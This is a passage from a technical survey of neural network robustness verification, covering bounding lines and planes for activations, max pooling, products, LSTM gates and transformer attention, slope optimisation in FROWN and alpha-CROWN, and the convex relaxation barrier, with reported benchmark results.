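Every slope gives a sound bound, but many of these bounds are needlessly loose. The upper hull of a curve is the lowest concave function above it. If an upper line's slope exceeds the hull's largest slope, the line touches the hull only at the left end. Reducing the slope to the hull's largest while keeping that point fixed gives a line that is still valid and lower everywhere else. The same argument rules out slopes below the hull's smallest, and the lower hull limits the lower line's slope in the same way.

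For Swish with inputs y between −1.5 and 5.5, the upper hull is the secant, so the only useful upper slope is 0.82. The lower hull follows the curve until y = 1.66 and then runs straight to the right end, so useful lower slopes range from −0.04 to 1.06.

SLiR estimates the hull from points on the curve. This is safe because the limits affect only how tight the lines are. For polynomials, *Efficient Convexification of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks with Polynomial Functional Forms* (Li, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) computes the hull exactly by finding the lines that touch the curve at two points.

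The search adjusts a number θ, and a sigmoid of θ sets how far the slope lies between its two limits, so the slope always stays in the useful range. Across six MNIST networks, SLiR certified 360 images after tuning. When Kern and colleagues allowed every slope that the function takes on the interval, the total fell to 340. When they kept the hull's limits but adjusted the slopes directly instead of through θ, the total was 346. Replacing their improved version of Piyavskii's method with the original reduced the total only to 356.

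The methods need different preparation and do different amounts of work at each neuron:

| Method | Preparation | Work at each neuron | Constant time per neuron? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Hand-made rules for simple operations | One rule per operation | Yes, if each rule is |
| LinSyn | None | Linear program, local search and solver | No |
| SOL | None | Sampling and Lipschitz optimisation | No |
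| Example-guided | Templates for each box of intervals | Lookup and a small formula | Yes, within the prepared range |
| Tangent-point search | None | Repeated multiplication in each of 150 trials | No |
| SLiR with a formula | Formula for the critical points | A few function values | Yes, for a given slope |
| SLiR with an envelope | Envelope for each layer | One value per segment | Depends on the number of segments |

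SLiR also has to find its first slopes. By default, it takes 100 gradient steps to reduce the area between each neuron's lines. The number of steps is fixed, but running them takes far longer than evaluating a closed formula.

### What SLiR certified

Kern and colleagues tested convolutional networks with six activation functions, using 100 images per network and skipping those that the network misclassified. The l∞ perturbations were 8/255 for MNIST and 1/255 for CIFAR-10. Besides GELU, Swish and Mish, the functions were LiSHT, which is y·tanh(y), AtanSq, which is arctan(y)² − y, and LogLog, which is 1 − exp(−eʸ). The table gives the number of images certified with the initial lines and after 20 steps of slope tuning:

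| Activation | MNIST, α-CROWN | MNIST, SLiR | CIFAR-10, α-CROWN | CIFAR-10, SLiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 64 → 70 | 72 → 75 | 11 → 14 | 20 → 21 |
| Swish | 34 → 47 | 76 → 76 | 2 → 5 | 23 → 23 |
| Mish | 0 → 6 | 63 → 66 | 0 → 1 | 19 → 20 |
| LiSHT | 0 → 9 | 81 → 86 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| AtanSq | 1 → 3 | 18 → 25 | 0 → 3 | 15 → 16 |
| LogLog | numerical failure | 23 → 32 | numerical failure | 26 → 28 |

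α-CROWN comes closest on GELU, the one function in the table for which it has a hand-made rule. In Paulsen and Wang's earlier test, auto_LiRPA still decomposed GELU and certified only 1% of the MNIST images, so the hand-made rule probably accounts for most of the rise to 64. For Swish, which the library still decomposes, the figure of 34 has not changed.

SLiR's initial lines certify about as many images as those of the older synthesis methods. On the MNIST networks, LinSyn certified 72 images with GELU and 76 with Swish, and SOL certified 73 and 76. The large gains over α-CROWN therefore come mainly from bounding the function as a whole, which LinSyn already did in 2022. SLiR's own contribution is the ability to tune these lines afterwards. Tuning certified up to nine more images on the MNIST networks, though none with Swish, and at most two more on the CIFAR-10 networks. Kern and colleagues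 suggest that the CIFAR-10 neurons have narrower pre-activation intervals, which leave less room for choosing slopes.

The paper's largest reported gain, 7.8 times as many verified properties, comes from LiSHT on MNIST, where SLiR certified 86 images and the example-guided method certified 11. An attack failed on 95 images for that network, so at most nine more could be certified. On CIFAR-10 with LiSHT, the attack failed on 56 images, and no method certified any of them.

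SLiR takes much longer than α-CROWN to initialise. For the 100 MNIST images, it took 647 seconds with GELU, 567 with Swish and 950 with LiSHT, while α-CROWN took between 7 and 10. Tuning narrows the relative gap, because both tools then spend most of their time on repeated passes over the network. With Swish, the totals were 5,860 seconds for SLiR and 3,959 for α-CROWN. But SLiR's initial lines certified 76 images after 567 seconds, while α-CROWN certified only 47 after tuning. On the CIFAR-10 network with Mish, where decomposition adds the most depth, α-CROWN took four times as long as SLiR.

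The advantage is much smaller for functions that already have good rules. On two MNIST networks with six layers of 500 neurons, SLiR's closed form initially certified 29 images with sigmoid and 16 with tanh, compared with 27 and 10 for α-CROWN. After tuning, SLiR certified 33 and 21, while α-CROWN certified 33 and 20. Using the envelope instead of the formula reduced SLiR's tuned sigmoid result to 31, so the small errors in the envelope can prevent a few images from being certified.

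### Bounds on the derivative

Neural barrier functions also require bounds on the network's gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of weight matrices and the slopes f′(y) of the neurons, so a verifier must bound f′ on each interval [l, u]. Like GELU and Swish, these derivatives usually lack ready-made bounding rules. In α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues extend the network with operations that compute the gradient, then bound these operations with the same linear methods as the rest of the network.

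In *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a simpler rule in their tool LightCROWN. It takes the exact minimum and maximum of f′ on the interval. These can occur only at l, at u, or where f″ is zero, so the rule needs only a few evaluations and takes constant time.

The derivative of tanh has its maximum of 1 at zero and falls on both sides. Between −1 and 2, it therefore ranges from 0.071 at y = 2, the end further from zero, to 1. For Swish, f″ is zero at ±2.40. Between −1 and 4, the derivative ranges from 0.072 at the left end to 1.100 at the interior point y = 2.40.

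No other pair of constant bounds can be tighter, but sloping lines can be. Between 1 and 2, the derivative of tanh falls from 0.420 to 0.071, so the tightest horizontal lines enclose an area of 0.349. The secant and the midpoint tangent enclose an area of only 0.065. The 2025 study that applied linear bound propagation to barrier functions used sloping lines like these, but the LightCROWN experiments did not include its method.

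The experiments used tanh networks with one hidden layer to describe the safe states of three simulated systems. The program divides the boundary of the safe set into small regions and tries to certify each one. It finds these regions by comparing signs at the corners of grid cells, so it can miss a cell that the boundary enters and leaves through the same side. On a quadrotor network trained to resist perturbations, LightCROWN certified 92.8% of the regions in 903 seconds, while a CROWN-based program certified 37.5% in 1,503 seconds. On a similarly trained network for a car, LightCROWN certified 90.5% and the CROWN-based program 75.6%.

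With ordinary training and a stricter safety condition, LightCROWN sometimes certified less than CROWN, for example 47.9% of the car's regions compared with CROWN's 50.5%. The paper attributes this to LightCROWN's bounds clustering just below zero while some of CROWN's are further below. But the paper also states that LightCROWN's bounds are always at least as tight as CROWN's. If that were true, LightCROWN would certify every region that CROWN does. The two programs must therefore differ in more than the range of f′, and that difference may also account for part of LightCROWN's gains.

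## Units with several inputs: max pooling, gates and attention

The activation functions in the earlier sections each take one input, but many networks also contain units that combine several. A max-pooling unit outputs the largest of its inputs, while gates and attention layers multiply inputs together. The inputs of such a unit range over a box, with one interval [lᵢ, uᵢ] per input, and the two bounding lines become planes of the form a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b.

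Backward substitution hardly changes. If a unit has coefficient v, inserting its plane adds v times the plane's slope aᵢ to the coefficient of each input xᵢ. The midpoint argument for sigmoid also applies. A plane's average height over a box is its height at the centre, so the valid upper plane with the lowest height at the centre leaves the least volume between itself and the surface. Finding that plane is harder than finding a line. An upper plane for a convex surface must lie on or above the surface at all 2ⁿ corners of the box, and if the surface curves both upward and downward, the best plane may have no simple formula.

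### Three pairs of planes for max pooling

*CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) extended CROWN to convolutional networks. Most layers in these networks are linear and need no new bounds. These include batch normalisation, which is a fixed rescaling after training. CNN-Cert stores the coefficients of backward substitution as filters instead of full matrices. This reduced the running time on a four-layer MNIST network with 34,720 hidden neurons to 17 seconds, from 173 seconds with Fast-Lin.

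Max pooling does need planes. CNN-Cert first discards any input that can never be the largest. Its upper plane is then

γ + Σ (uᵢ − γ)(xᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ).

This plane has height γ when every input is at its lower limit, and height uᵢ when only xᵢ is at its upper limit. The soundness proof holds for any γ between the largest lower limit and the smallest upper limit. Within this range, CNN-Cert uses the γ that makes the coefficients add up to 1, if there is one. The lower plane then has the same coefficients but no constant, so it is a weighted average of the inputs. It is sound because an average never exceeds the maximum.

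Ti-Lin and MaxLin use other planes. Suppose a unit takes the maximum of x₁, between 0 and 4, and x₂, between 1 and 2. At the centre of the box, where x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1.5, the true output is 2:

| Method | γ | Upper plane | Height at centre | Greatest height | Lower plane | Height at centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-Cert | 1.6 | 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 1.2 | 3 | 4.4 | 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ | 1.8 |
| Ti-Lin | 1 | 0.75x₁ + x₂ | 3 | 5 | x₁ | 2 |
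| MaxLin | 2 | 0.5x₁ + 2 | 3 | 4 | x₁ | 2 |

Xiao and colleagues, who developed Ti-Lin, call a plane neuron-wise tightest if the volume between it and the function is as small as possible. All three upper planes meet this definition here, although their greatest heights differ. The centre is halfway between the corner (4, 1), where the output is 4, and the corner (0, 2), where the output is 2, so no valid upper plane can be lower than 3 at the centre. With two overlapping inputs, the formula gives this height for every permitted γ.

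With more inputs, CNN-Cert's upper plane is looser than those of Ti-Lin and MaxLin. For four inputs between 0 and 1, such as the pixels in a 2 × 2 window, CNN-Cert's plane has an average height of 1.25, although the unit never outputs more than 1. Ti-Lin and MaxLin both use a horizontal upper plane at 1. For the lower plane, both use the input with the highest midpoint, which equals the maximum at the centre of the box.

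*Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces MaxLin. Let xᵢ be the input with the highest upper limit. MaxLin replaces all the other inputs with the second-highest upper limit. This leaves a ReLU in xᵢ with its kink moved to that second-highest limit, and the upper plane is its secant. Computing this plane, like computing Ti-Lin's planes, takes constant time for a window of fixed size.

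The paper argues that pooling usually follows an activation function, so the volume should be measured over that function's inputs. It calls a plane that minimises this volume block-wise tightest, and proves that MaxLin's upper plane has this property after a ReLU with the usual upper line. For two ReLUs with pre-activations from −1 to 2 and lower lines of slope 1, a verifier that computes the output limits from these lines gets −1 to 2 instead of 0 to 2. Ti-Lin's plane is then x₁ + x₂ + 1, which averages 3 once the ReLUs' upper lines are inserted, compared with 2 for MaxLin's. If the verifier uses the fact that a ReLU never outputs less than 0, Ti-Lin's plane becomes x₁ + x₂ and its average also falls to 2, so MaxLin's advantage in this example comes entirely from the loose lower limits.

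### How much the pooling planes matter

Boopathy and colleagues tested a LeNet-style MNIST classifier with and without pooling. Pooling lowered the average certified l∞ radius from 0.0273 to 0.0120, even though the average size of successful attacks rose from 0.124 to 0.171. This suggests that much of the drop in certified radius came from loose planes rather than a less robust network.

Ti-Lin's first tests covered 13 ReLU networks with pooling, for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). Its l∞ radii were 37% to 114% larger than CNN-Cert's and 8% to 26% larger than those from DeepPoly's pooling rule. The largest gain over CNN-Cert was 235.54%, for l₁ perturbations on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network (the abstract misprints it as 253.54%). A later paper on Ti-Lin, *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation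 Zone*, reports gains of up to 78.6% in certified accuracy, which depends on the chosen ε.

The MaxLin paper reports radii up to 110.60% larger than CNN-Cert's and 49.26% larger than Ti-Lin's, both on a five-layer MNIST network. But the two papers disagree about Ti-Lin, as these l∞ radii show:

| Network | CNN-Cert, both papers | Ti-Lin, 2022 paper | Ti-Lin, 2024 paper | MaxLin, 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
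| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.0132 | 0.0257 | 0.0184 | 0.0208 |
| MNIST, 5 layers | 0.0129 | 0.0238 | 0.0182 | 0.0271 |
| MNIST, 8 layers | 0.0085 | 0.0166 | 0.0122 | 0.0167 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 0.0011 | 0.0019 | 0.0013 | 0.0015 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 0.0006 | 0.0011 | 0.0007 | 0.0009 |

The papers share ten MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, each tested in three norms. Both report the same CNN-Cert radii in all 30 cases, but Ti-Lin's 2022 radius is larger than MaxLin's in 25 of them. In the 2024 paper, the tools differ only in their pooling planes. If the tools in the 2022 paper also differed in their ReLU lines, part of Ti-Lin's original gain did not come from pooling. Either way, the ranking of Ti-Lin and MaxLin is uncertain.

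In a separate test on 11 networks using the verifier ERAN, MaxLin's median gain was 24% over DeepPoly's rule but only 3% over 3DCertify, which searches a set of candidate planes. 3DCertify took 1.2 to 5.1 times as long as MaxLin.

### Planes for a product

The McCormick planes, which earlier sections used for Swish and for barrier functions, come from multiplying the distance between x and one of its limits by the distance between y and one of its limits. The four combinations give two lower planes and two upper planes:

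| Product that is at least 0 | Resulting plane | Exact where |
|---|---|---|
| (x − l_x)(y − l_y) | xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y | x = l_x or y = l_y |
| (u_x − x)(u_y − y) | xy ≥ u_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·u_y | x = u_x or y = u_y |
| (x − l_x)(u_y − y) | xy ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y | x = l_x or y = u_y |
| (u_x − x)(y − l_y) | xy ≤ l_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·l_y | x = u_x or y = l_y |

The rule takes constant time because the coefficients are the limits. The error of each plane is the product in the first column. At the centre of the box, this error is a quarter of the box's area, and no bounding plane can be closer there, by the same argument about opposite corners as for max pooling. Each plane therefore leaves the least possible volume, as does any weighted average of the two planes on the same side.

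### Gates in recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory from step to step. In an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, gates control this memory. At each step, the new memory is f·c + i·g, where c is the old memory, f and i are sigmoid gates, and g is the candidate content, given by a tanh. Each term is a product of two uncertain quantities.

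Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, treat each step as a layer and apply backward substitution through the sequence. Each item contributes its own dual-norm term, so the method can also certify changes to a single word. For the gates, POPQORN treats sigmoid times tanh as one function of two pre-activations and finds the bounding planes by gradient descent.

A constant-time alternative is to bound the sigmoid and the tanh by lines and then use a product plane. If both pre-activations range from −1 to 1, the resulting lower plane is 0.194 below the true product at the centre. Any lower plane for the combined function must be at least 0.176 below it there, so searching for a better plane could reduce this error by at most 9%. For pre-activations from −3 to 3, a search could reduce the error by at most 15%.

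### Attention

A transformer processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, with self-attention layers. For each word, the layer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies one word's query by another word's key, entry by entry, and adds the results to get a score. Softmax turns each word's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer returns the weighted average of the values. An attacker who changes a word can affect both factors of a query-key product, and both the weights and the values in the average.

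One attention layer computes 204,800 query-key products for a 20-word sentence with 512 numbers per word. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore rejects POPQORN's gradient search as too slow and uses the first and third planes in the table for every product. It bounds the attention layers by forward propagation and uses backward passes elsewhere, which reduces the work of the backward passes by a factor proportional to the sentence's length.

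Softmax is harder. The weight for a score z₁ is exp(z₁) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all the scores. Shi and colleagues break this into steps for which simple bounds exist:

1. Bound each exponential between a tangent and a secant, since it is convex.
2. Add the exponentials, which is exact.
3. Bound the reciprocal of the sum, which is convex for positive inputs.
4. Multiply exp(z₁) by the reciprocal, using the product planes.

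The last step loses the most important dependency, because exp(z₁) is also part of the sum. For two scores between −1 and 1, the true weight is at most 0.88, reached when z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1. With secants above, midpoint tangents below and the third product plane, the four steps give an upper bound of 3.51, although a weight can never exceed 1. The gap is much smaller on narrow intervals. For scores between −0.1 and 0.1, the bound is 0.566 and the true maximum is 0.550.

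With two scores, softmax is just the sigmoid of z₁ − z₂. Bounding it in this form keeps the dependency, and the endpoint tangent gives an upper bound of 0.94 for scores between −1 and 1. With more scores, there is no longer a single difference to bound. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, derive curved bounds for softmax and take their tangent planes at the midpoint of the input range. These planes certified more cases than the existing linear bounds, on three MNIST networks with self-attention and on a transformer that classifies the sentiment of sentences. Another verifier adds the constraint that the weights sum to 1, as Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) note in *Are Transformers More Robust?*

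### ReLU-style refinement for transformers

Shi and colleagues always use the same plane on each side of a product, although the other plane is equally good by volume. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two. If L₁ and L₂ are the lower planes, the higher of them at any point is

max(L₁, L₂) = L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁).

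This has a kink, but replacing the ReLU with a lower line of slope α gives a plane, (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂. Setting α to 0 gives L₁, which is Shi and colleagues' plane, and setting it to 1 gives L₂. The upper planes work the same way.

As with ReLU, the best α depends on the rest of the network. Suppose a query entry is q = 1 + x and a key entry is k = x, with x between −1 and 1. The product qk has two lower planes, −q and q + 2k − 2. In terms of x, these are −1 − x, with minimum −2, and 3x − 1, with minimum −4. Giving the second plane weight α = 0.25 and the first weight 0.75 cancels the x terms and raises the lower bound to −1. The true minimum of qk is −0.25.

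The paper's tool, BuFFeT, has two versions. One tunes every α by gradient search on the output margin. The other uses DeepPoly's rule, which sets α to 0 or 1 by comparing the two ends of the ReLU's input range. As printed, the formula for that range always gives plus and minus the area of the box (here −4 to 4), so the comparison is a tie for every product and doesn't determine α. The results differ from the baseline's, so the program must either compute the range in another way or set α according to rounding errors and its treatment of ties.

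Liu and colleagues tested ten sentiment classifiers, five trained on film reviews (the SST dataset) and five on Yelp reviews. Eight were standard transformers with one to six layers, eight attention heads and a hidden size of 512. The other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. They ran 140 verification tasks on each classifier, in which an attacker could change one word by a bounded l₁ distance.

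With one layer, both versions certified about the same radii as Shi and colleagues' method. With six layers, the rule certified radii up to 1.8 times as large and the search up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT, the largest gain was about 2.7 times. These are the best individual cases. The rule sometimes did worse than the baseline, while the search did so only once. The average times in seconds on the SST networks were:

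| Network | Shi and colleagues | BuFFeT, rule | BuFFeT, search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 102 |
| 6 layers | 11.4 | 12.6 | 974 |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 | 5.3 | 281 |

A smaller test on the three-layer SST network fixed the radius and compared the lower bounds on the margin. The search improved the bound by 0.46% on average, Wei and colleagues' softmax bounds improved it by 1.18%, and the two together improved it by 1.61%. On this network, tightening softmax helped more than tightening the query-key products.

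The standard transformers in the main tests also leave out the division by the standard deviation that normalisation layers usually perform, another operation that is hard to bound. The certificates cover small changes to the vector that represents a word. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that few real words may lie within the certified radius of that vector, so a certificate does not by itself show that a classifier withstands replacing words with synonyms.

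## Optimised slopes, and the limit of bounding neurons one at a time

The best slope for a ReLU's lower line depends on the later layers, so no formula in l and u can always find it. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound line, so a program can try different slopes in that range and keep the one that gives the best bound on the output. A fixed rule can still supply the first guess.

### Gradient search on the slopes

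In the two-neuron network, whose output is ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), the adaptive slope a = 1 for ReLU(z₁) gives a lower bound of −2.5, while the true minimum is −1.5. The substituted linear function is lowest at x₁ = x₂ = −1, where z₁ is −1.5. Since a multiplies z₁, the gradient of the bound with respect to a is −1.5, so the search lowers a to raise the bound.

With a step size of 0.2, the search takes three steps:

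| Slope a | Lower bound on the output | Worst input (x₁, x₂) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | (−1, −1) | −1.5 |
| 0.7 | −2.05 | (−1, −1) | −1.5 |
| 0.4 | −1.8 | (1, −1) | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −1.75 | any x₁, with x₂ = −1 | – |

No slope gives a better bound than −1.75. Projected gradient descent keeps the slope between 0 and 1. Each row of the table is a valid proof, so the search can stop at any time without losing soundness.

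FROWN (Lyu et al., 2019) applies this search to S-shaped functions as well as ReLU. It describes each adjustable line by a single number, which is the slope for the lower line of a crossing ReLU and the point where the tangent touches the curve for an S-shaped function. On the interval from −2 to 3, the upper tangent to the sigmoid can touch anywhere between 0.92, where the endpoint tangent touches, and 3. All these tangents are valid, so the search doesn't need to check them separately. Where the secant is valid, it is the tightest line on that side, so no search is needed.

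FROWN also chooses a neuron's bounding lines separately for each later neuron, since the best slope can differ between them. This breaks self-consistency, one of the conditions under which backward substitution matches a linear program. Lyu and colleagues prove that replacing lines with tighter ones never loosens a self-consistent bound, but they observed cases where it did without self-consistency.

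"Fastened CROWN" compares FROWN with a linear programming solver that used two lower lines for each ReLU and up to three on each side of a sigmoid. The table shows each method's gain over CROWN's l∞ radius and its time per image on one processor. The motor networks diagnose faults in electric drives.

| Network (layers × neurons) | CROWN radius | FROWN gain | Solver gain | FROWN, seconds | Solver, seconds |
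|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor, 12 × 20, ReLU | 0.1996 | 25% | 37% | 4.4 | 9.5 |
| Motor, 12 × 20, sigmoid | 0.0782 | 93% | 38% | 8.7 | 153 |
| MNIST, 20 × 20, ReLU | 0.0183 | 31% | 34% | 43 | 199 |
| MNIST, 5 × 100, ReLU | 0.0261 | 6% | 7% | 10 | 446 |
| MNIST, 5 × 100, sigmoid | 0.0156 | 19% | 13% | 13 | 1,319 |

For ReLU, the solver's two lower lines and the secant form the complete triangle around the function, and FROWN came close to the solver's result on the MNIST networks. For sigmoid, three lines on each side don't fully capture the curve's shape, so FROWN could do better than the solver. Its sigmoid results are less reliable, however. In one test, the solver's radius was 23% smaller than CROWN's, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to the solver failing to converge or to the random choice of samples.

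On CIFAR-10 networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, the solver was too slow to use. FROWN's l∞ gains on these networks were 1% to 9% for ReLU and 18% to 38% for sigmoid. The largest gains were on the eight-layer networks.

### Optimising the inner intervals too

α-CROWN, from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, changes what the search optimises. FROWN tightens the bound on each neuron in turn, using the intervals it has already found for the earlier layers. α-CROWN follows the effect of each slope all the way to the output. A slope in the first layer changes the intervals in the second, which change the lines there, and the gradient accounts for this whole chain. The program computes it by automatic differentiation, as in neural network training, and runs on a graphics processor. (The printed formula for the lower bound minimises over the slopes, which would select the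 loosest bound. The search has to maximise.)

If the intervals stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program that uses the full triangle relaxation of each ReLU. In the two-neuron network, both give −1.75. The search is not guaranteed to find the best slopes, so in general its bound may be slightly looser than the linear program's.

But the search can also narrow the intervals, while the linear program has to keep l and u fixed. The upper line of a ReLU has slope u/(u − l), so making l and u variables would introduce products and quotients of variables, and the program would no longer be linear.

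Suppose the output y of the two-neuron network feeds another ReLU. With the adaptive slope, the interval for y runs from −2.5 to 2.5. The new ReLU's upper bounding line then has height 1.25 at y = 0, so a linear program built on this interval allows an output of 1.25 there, although the true output is 0. Changing the first layer's slope to 0.5 raises the lower limit of the interval to −1.75 and reduces the height to 1.03.

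Xu and colleagues show this effect on a real network. With slopes from a fixed rule, backward substitution gave a much looser bound than a linear program using the same intervals. Adjusting the slopes by gradient steps quickly made the bound tighter than the linear program's. A new linear program built from the optimised intervals then gave a slightly tighter bound still.

### The convex relaxation barrier

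Salman and colleagues asked how tight the bounds from any method of this kind could be. A convex relaxation replaces a curve with a convex region around it, meaning one with no dents or holes. The best layerwise relaxation uses the smallest such region for each activation. The region's edges are the curve's lower and upper hulls, which SLiR uses to limit its slopes. For a crossing ReLU, the region is the triangle bounded by 0, y and the secant. For tanh, the edges are two straight segments and parts of the curve.

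Every sound pair of lines encloses this region, so no choice of lines can give a better output bound than the region itself if both use the same intervals. This limit applies to Fast-Lin, DeepZ, Neurify, CROWN and DeepPoly. Salman and colleagues call it the convex relaxation barrier and prove that it also applies to methods that work with the dual problem, even if they start from the original network instead of a relaxation. It does not apply to exact verifiers or to methods that relax several neurons together.

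To measure the barrier on ReLU networks, they solved linear programs for the lower and upper limits of every hidden neuron, layer by layer, and then for the output. This took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They compared this method, LP-ALL, with Wong and Kolter's fast method, which uses the same parallel lines as Fast-Lin.

The table gives bounds on the robust error, the share of MNIST test images that some permitted perturbation can make the network misclassify. All three networks have two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The range in the last column comes from a mixed-integer solver, which can find the exact answer given enough time but was limited to an hour per image.

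| Training, and ε | Parallel lines, upper bound | LP-ALL, upper bound | Range for the true robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 75.9% | 65.7% | 20.4–48.7% |
| On attacked images, 0.1 | 71.3% | 61.6% | 16.3–34.4% |
| With the fast bound, 0.1 | 18.3% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

In the second row, the 22-year computation closed between 18% and 26% of the gap between the fast bound and the true value. Better slopes on such a network can gain at most those ten percentage points. In a separate test on ten MNIST images, the certified radii on networks with ordinary or attack-based training were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the perturbations that an attack found. Some of that difference may come from the attack missing smaller perturbations.

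The barrier matters less for networks trained to have tight bounds. For one such network with ε = 0.3, the fast method's upper bound on the error was 66.9%, LP-ALL's was 60.2% and the true error was 59.9%, so solving the linear programs removed almost all of the difference between the bound and the true error. Salman and colleagues point out that the network's error at this ε is too high for the extra precision to be very useful. They also note that even loose bounds can be useful in training, because the network can adapt to them.

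α-CROWN's success against linear programs does not break the barrier. It can beat a program that takes its hidden intervals from a cheap method, but LP-ALL optimises those intervals too. Each interval that α-CROWN finds comes from lines around the same triangles, so LP-ALL's interval is at least as narrow in the first layer where they could differ. Narrower intervals give smaller triangles, and the same argument then applies to the next layer, and so on to the output. What α-CROWN offers is a way to approach the barrier without solving two linear programs for every neuron.

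### How the gap grows with weights, width and depth

The barrier experiments measure the gap on particular networks. In *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, Tang (2022) analyses theoretically how the gap depends on the weights, the number of neurons, the number of layers and the choice of lines. Tang uses a general algorithm called IBP-Lin, which computes both interval arithmetic and linear bounds at each layer and keeps the tighter one, and concludes that tightness can depend heavily on the configuration of the trained network.

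A short calculation shows where this dependence comes from. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and an l∞ ball of radius ε, let Sᵢ be the sum of the absolute weights into neuron i. Its pre-activation interval has width 2εSᵢ. The gap between parallel lines is −lu/(u − l), which is at most a quarter of the width, or εSᵢ/2. If vᵢ is the neuron's weight in the output, the lower bound is below the true minimum by at most

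(ε/2) Σ |vᵢ|Sᵢ.

This limit grows with the weights in both layers and, if the weights stay the same size, with the number of neurons. The neurons' contributions to the output can cancel, but their error allowances in this formula always add up, so a wide network can have a small margin and a large gap. For the two-neuron network, the formula allows an error of 2, while the parallel slopes lose only 0.44.

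Depth can have a stronger effect because each layer's intervals are inputs to the next. ReLU never widens an interval, so in IBP-Lin a layer multiplies the width by at most the largest sum of absolute weights into any of its neurons. If this sum is 3 in every layer, five more layers can widen the intervals by a factor of up to 243. This is again a worst case, but the cancellation that backward substitution preserves can keep the actual growth much lower.

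### Relaxing a neuron together with its inputs

The triangle treats ReLU(x₁ − x₂) as a function of the difference, z₂. One way past the barrier is to treat a ReLU as a function of all the inputs to its weighted sum instead. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues derived the tightest convex region for this function when the inputs range over a box.

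In the two-neuron network, x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the usual upper line for ReLU(z₂) is 0.5(x₁ − x₂ + 2). The new region replaces it with two planes, x₁ + 1 and 1 − x₂. Both are valid upper bounds, and their average is the old line, so the lower of the two is never above it. At x₁ = x₂ = −1, the old line equals 1 and the plane x₁ + 1 equals 0, the true value.

Combining the plane x₁ + 1 with the adaptive lower line for ReLU(z₁) gives

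y ≥ (x₁ + x₂ + 0.5) − (x₁ + 1) = x₂ − 0.5.

The minimum is −1.5, which is exact. No slope could achieve this with the old upper line.

With more inputs, the number of planes can grow exponentially. A neuron with 20 inputs can have almost two million. But for any given input, a procedure that takes time proportional to the number of inputs finds the lowest plane. The algorithm FastC2V uses it as follows:

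1. Compute a bound by backward substitution with DeepPoly's lines, and note the input where the linear function is lowest.
2. Run a forward pass from that input, giving each neuron the value of the line that the backward pass used.
3. If one of the new planes is below a neuron's value at that point, replace the neuron's upper line with the lowest such plane.
4. Repeat the backward pass and keep the better bound.

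In the example, step 1 gives −2.5 at x₁ = x₂ = −1. At that point, the old upper line has height 1, and the planes have heights 0 and 2. The algorithm therefore selects the plane with height 0, x₁ + 1, and the second pass gives the exact answer.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested FastC2V on the first 1,000 test images for each of seven networks, leaving out misclassified ones. They also added the new planes to a linear program, in a method called OptC2V. The table gives the number of images certified, with the average seconds per image in brackets:

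| Network | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle linear program | OptC2V | No attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 160 (0.7) | 279 (8.7) | 201 (51) | 429 (137) | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 259 (5.6) | 392 (57) | 307 (2,825) | 528 (3,451) | 911 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 652 (7.4) | 691 (16) | 743 (25) | 771 (102) | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 359 (2.8) | 390 (15) | 373 (38) | 398 (105) | 482 |

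The triangle linear program used a solver to compute every neuron's interval, so it is essentially the barrier that Salman and colleagues measured. FastC2V certified more images than the linear program on six of the seven networks, with only one upper plane per neuron. The exception was the large convolutional network, which had been trained to be easier to certify.

The planes are the tightest possible only if the neuron's inputs can take any combination of values in the box. This is true in the first layer for l∞ perturbations. In later layers, the inputs are outputs of other neurons, and the box ignores how they depend on each other.

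### Relaxing several neurons together

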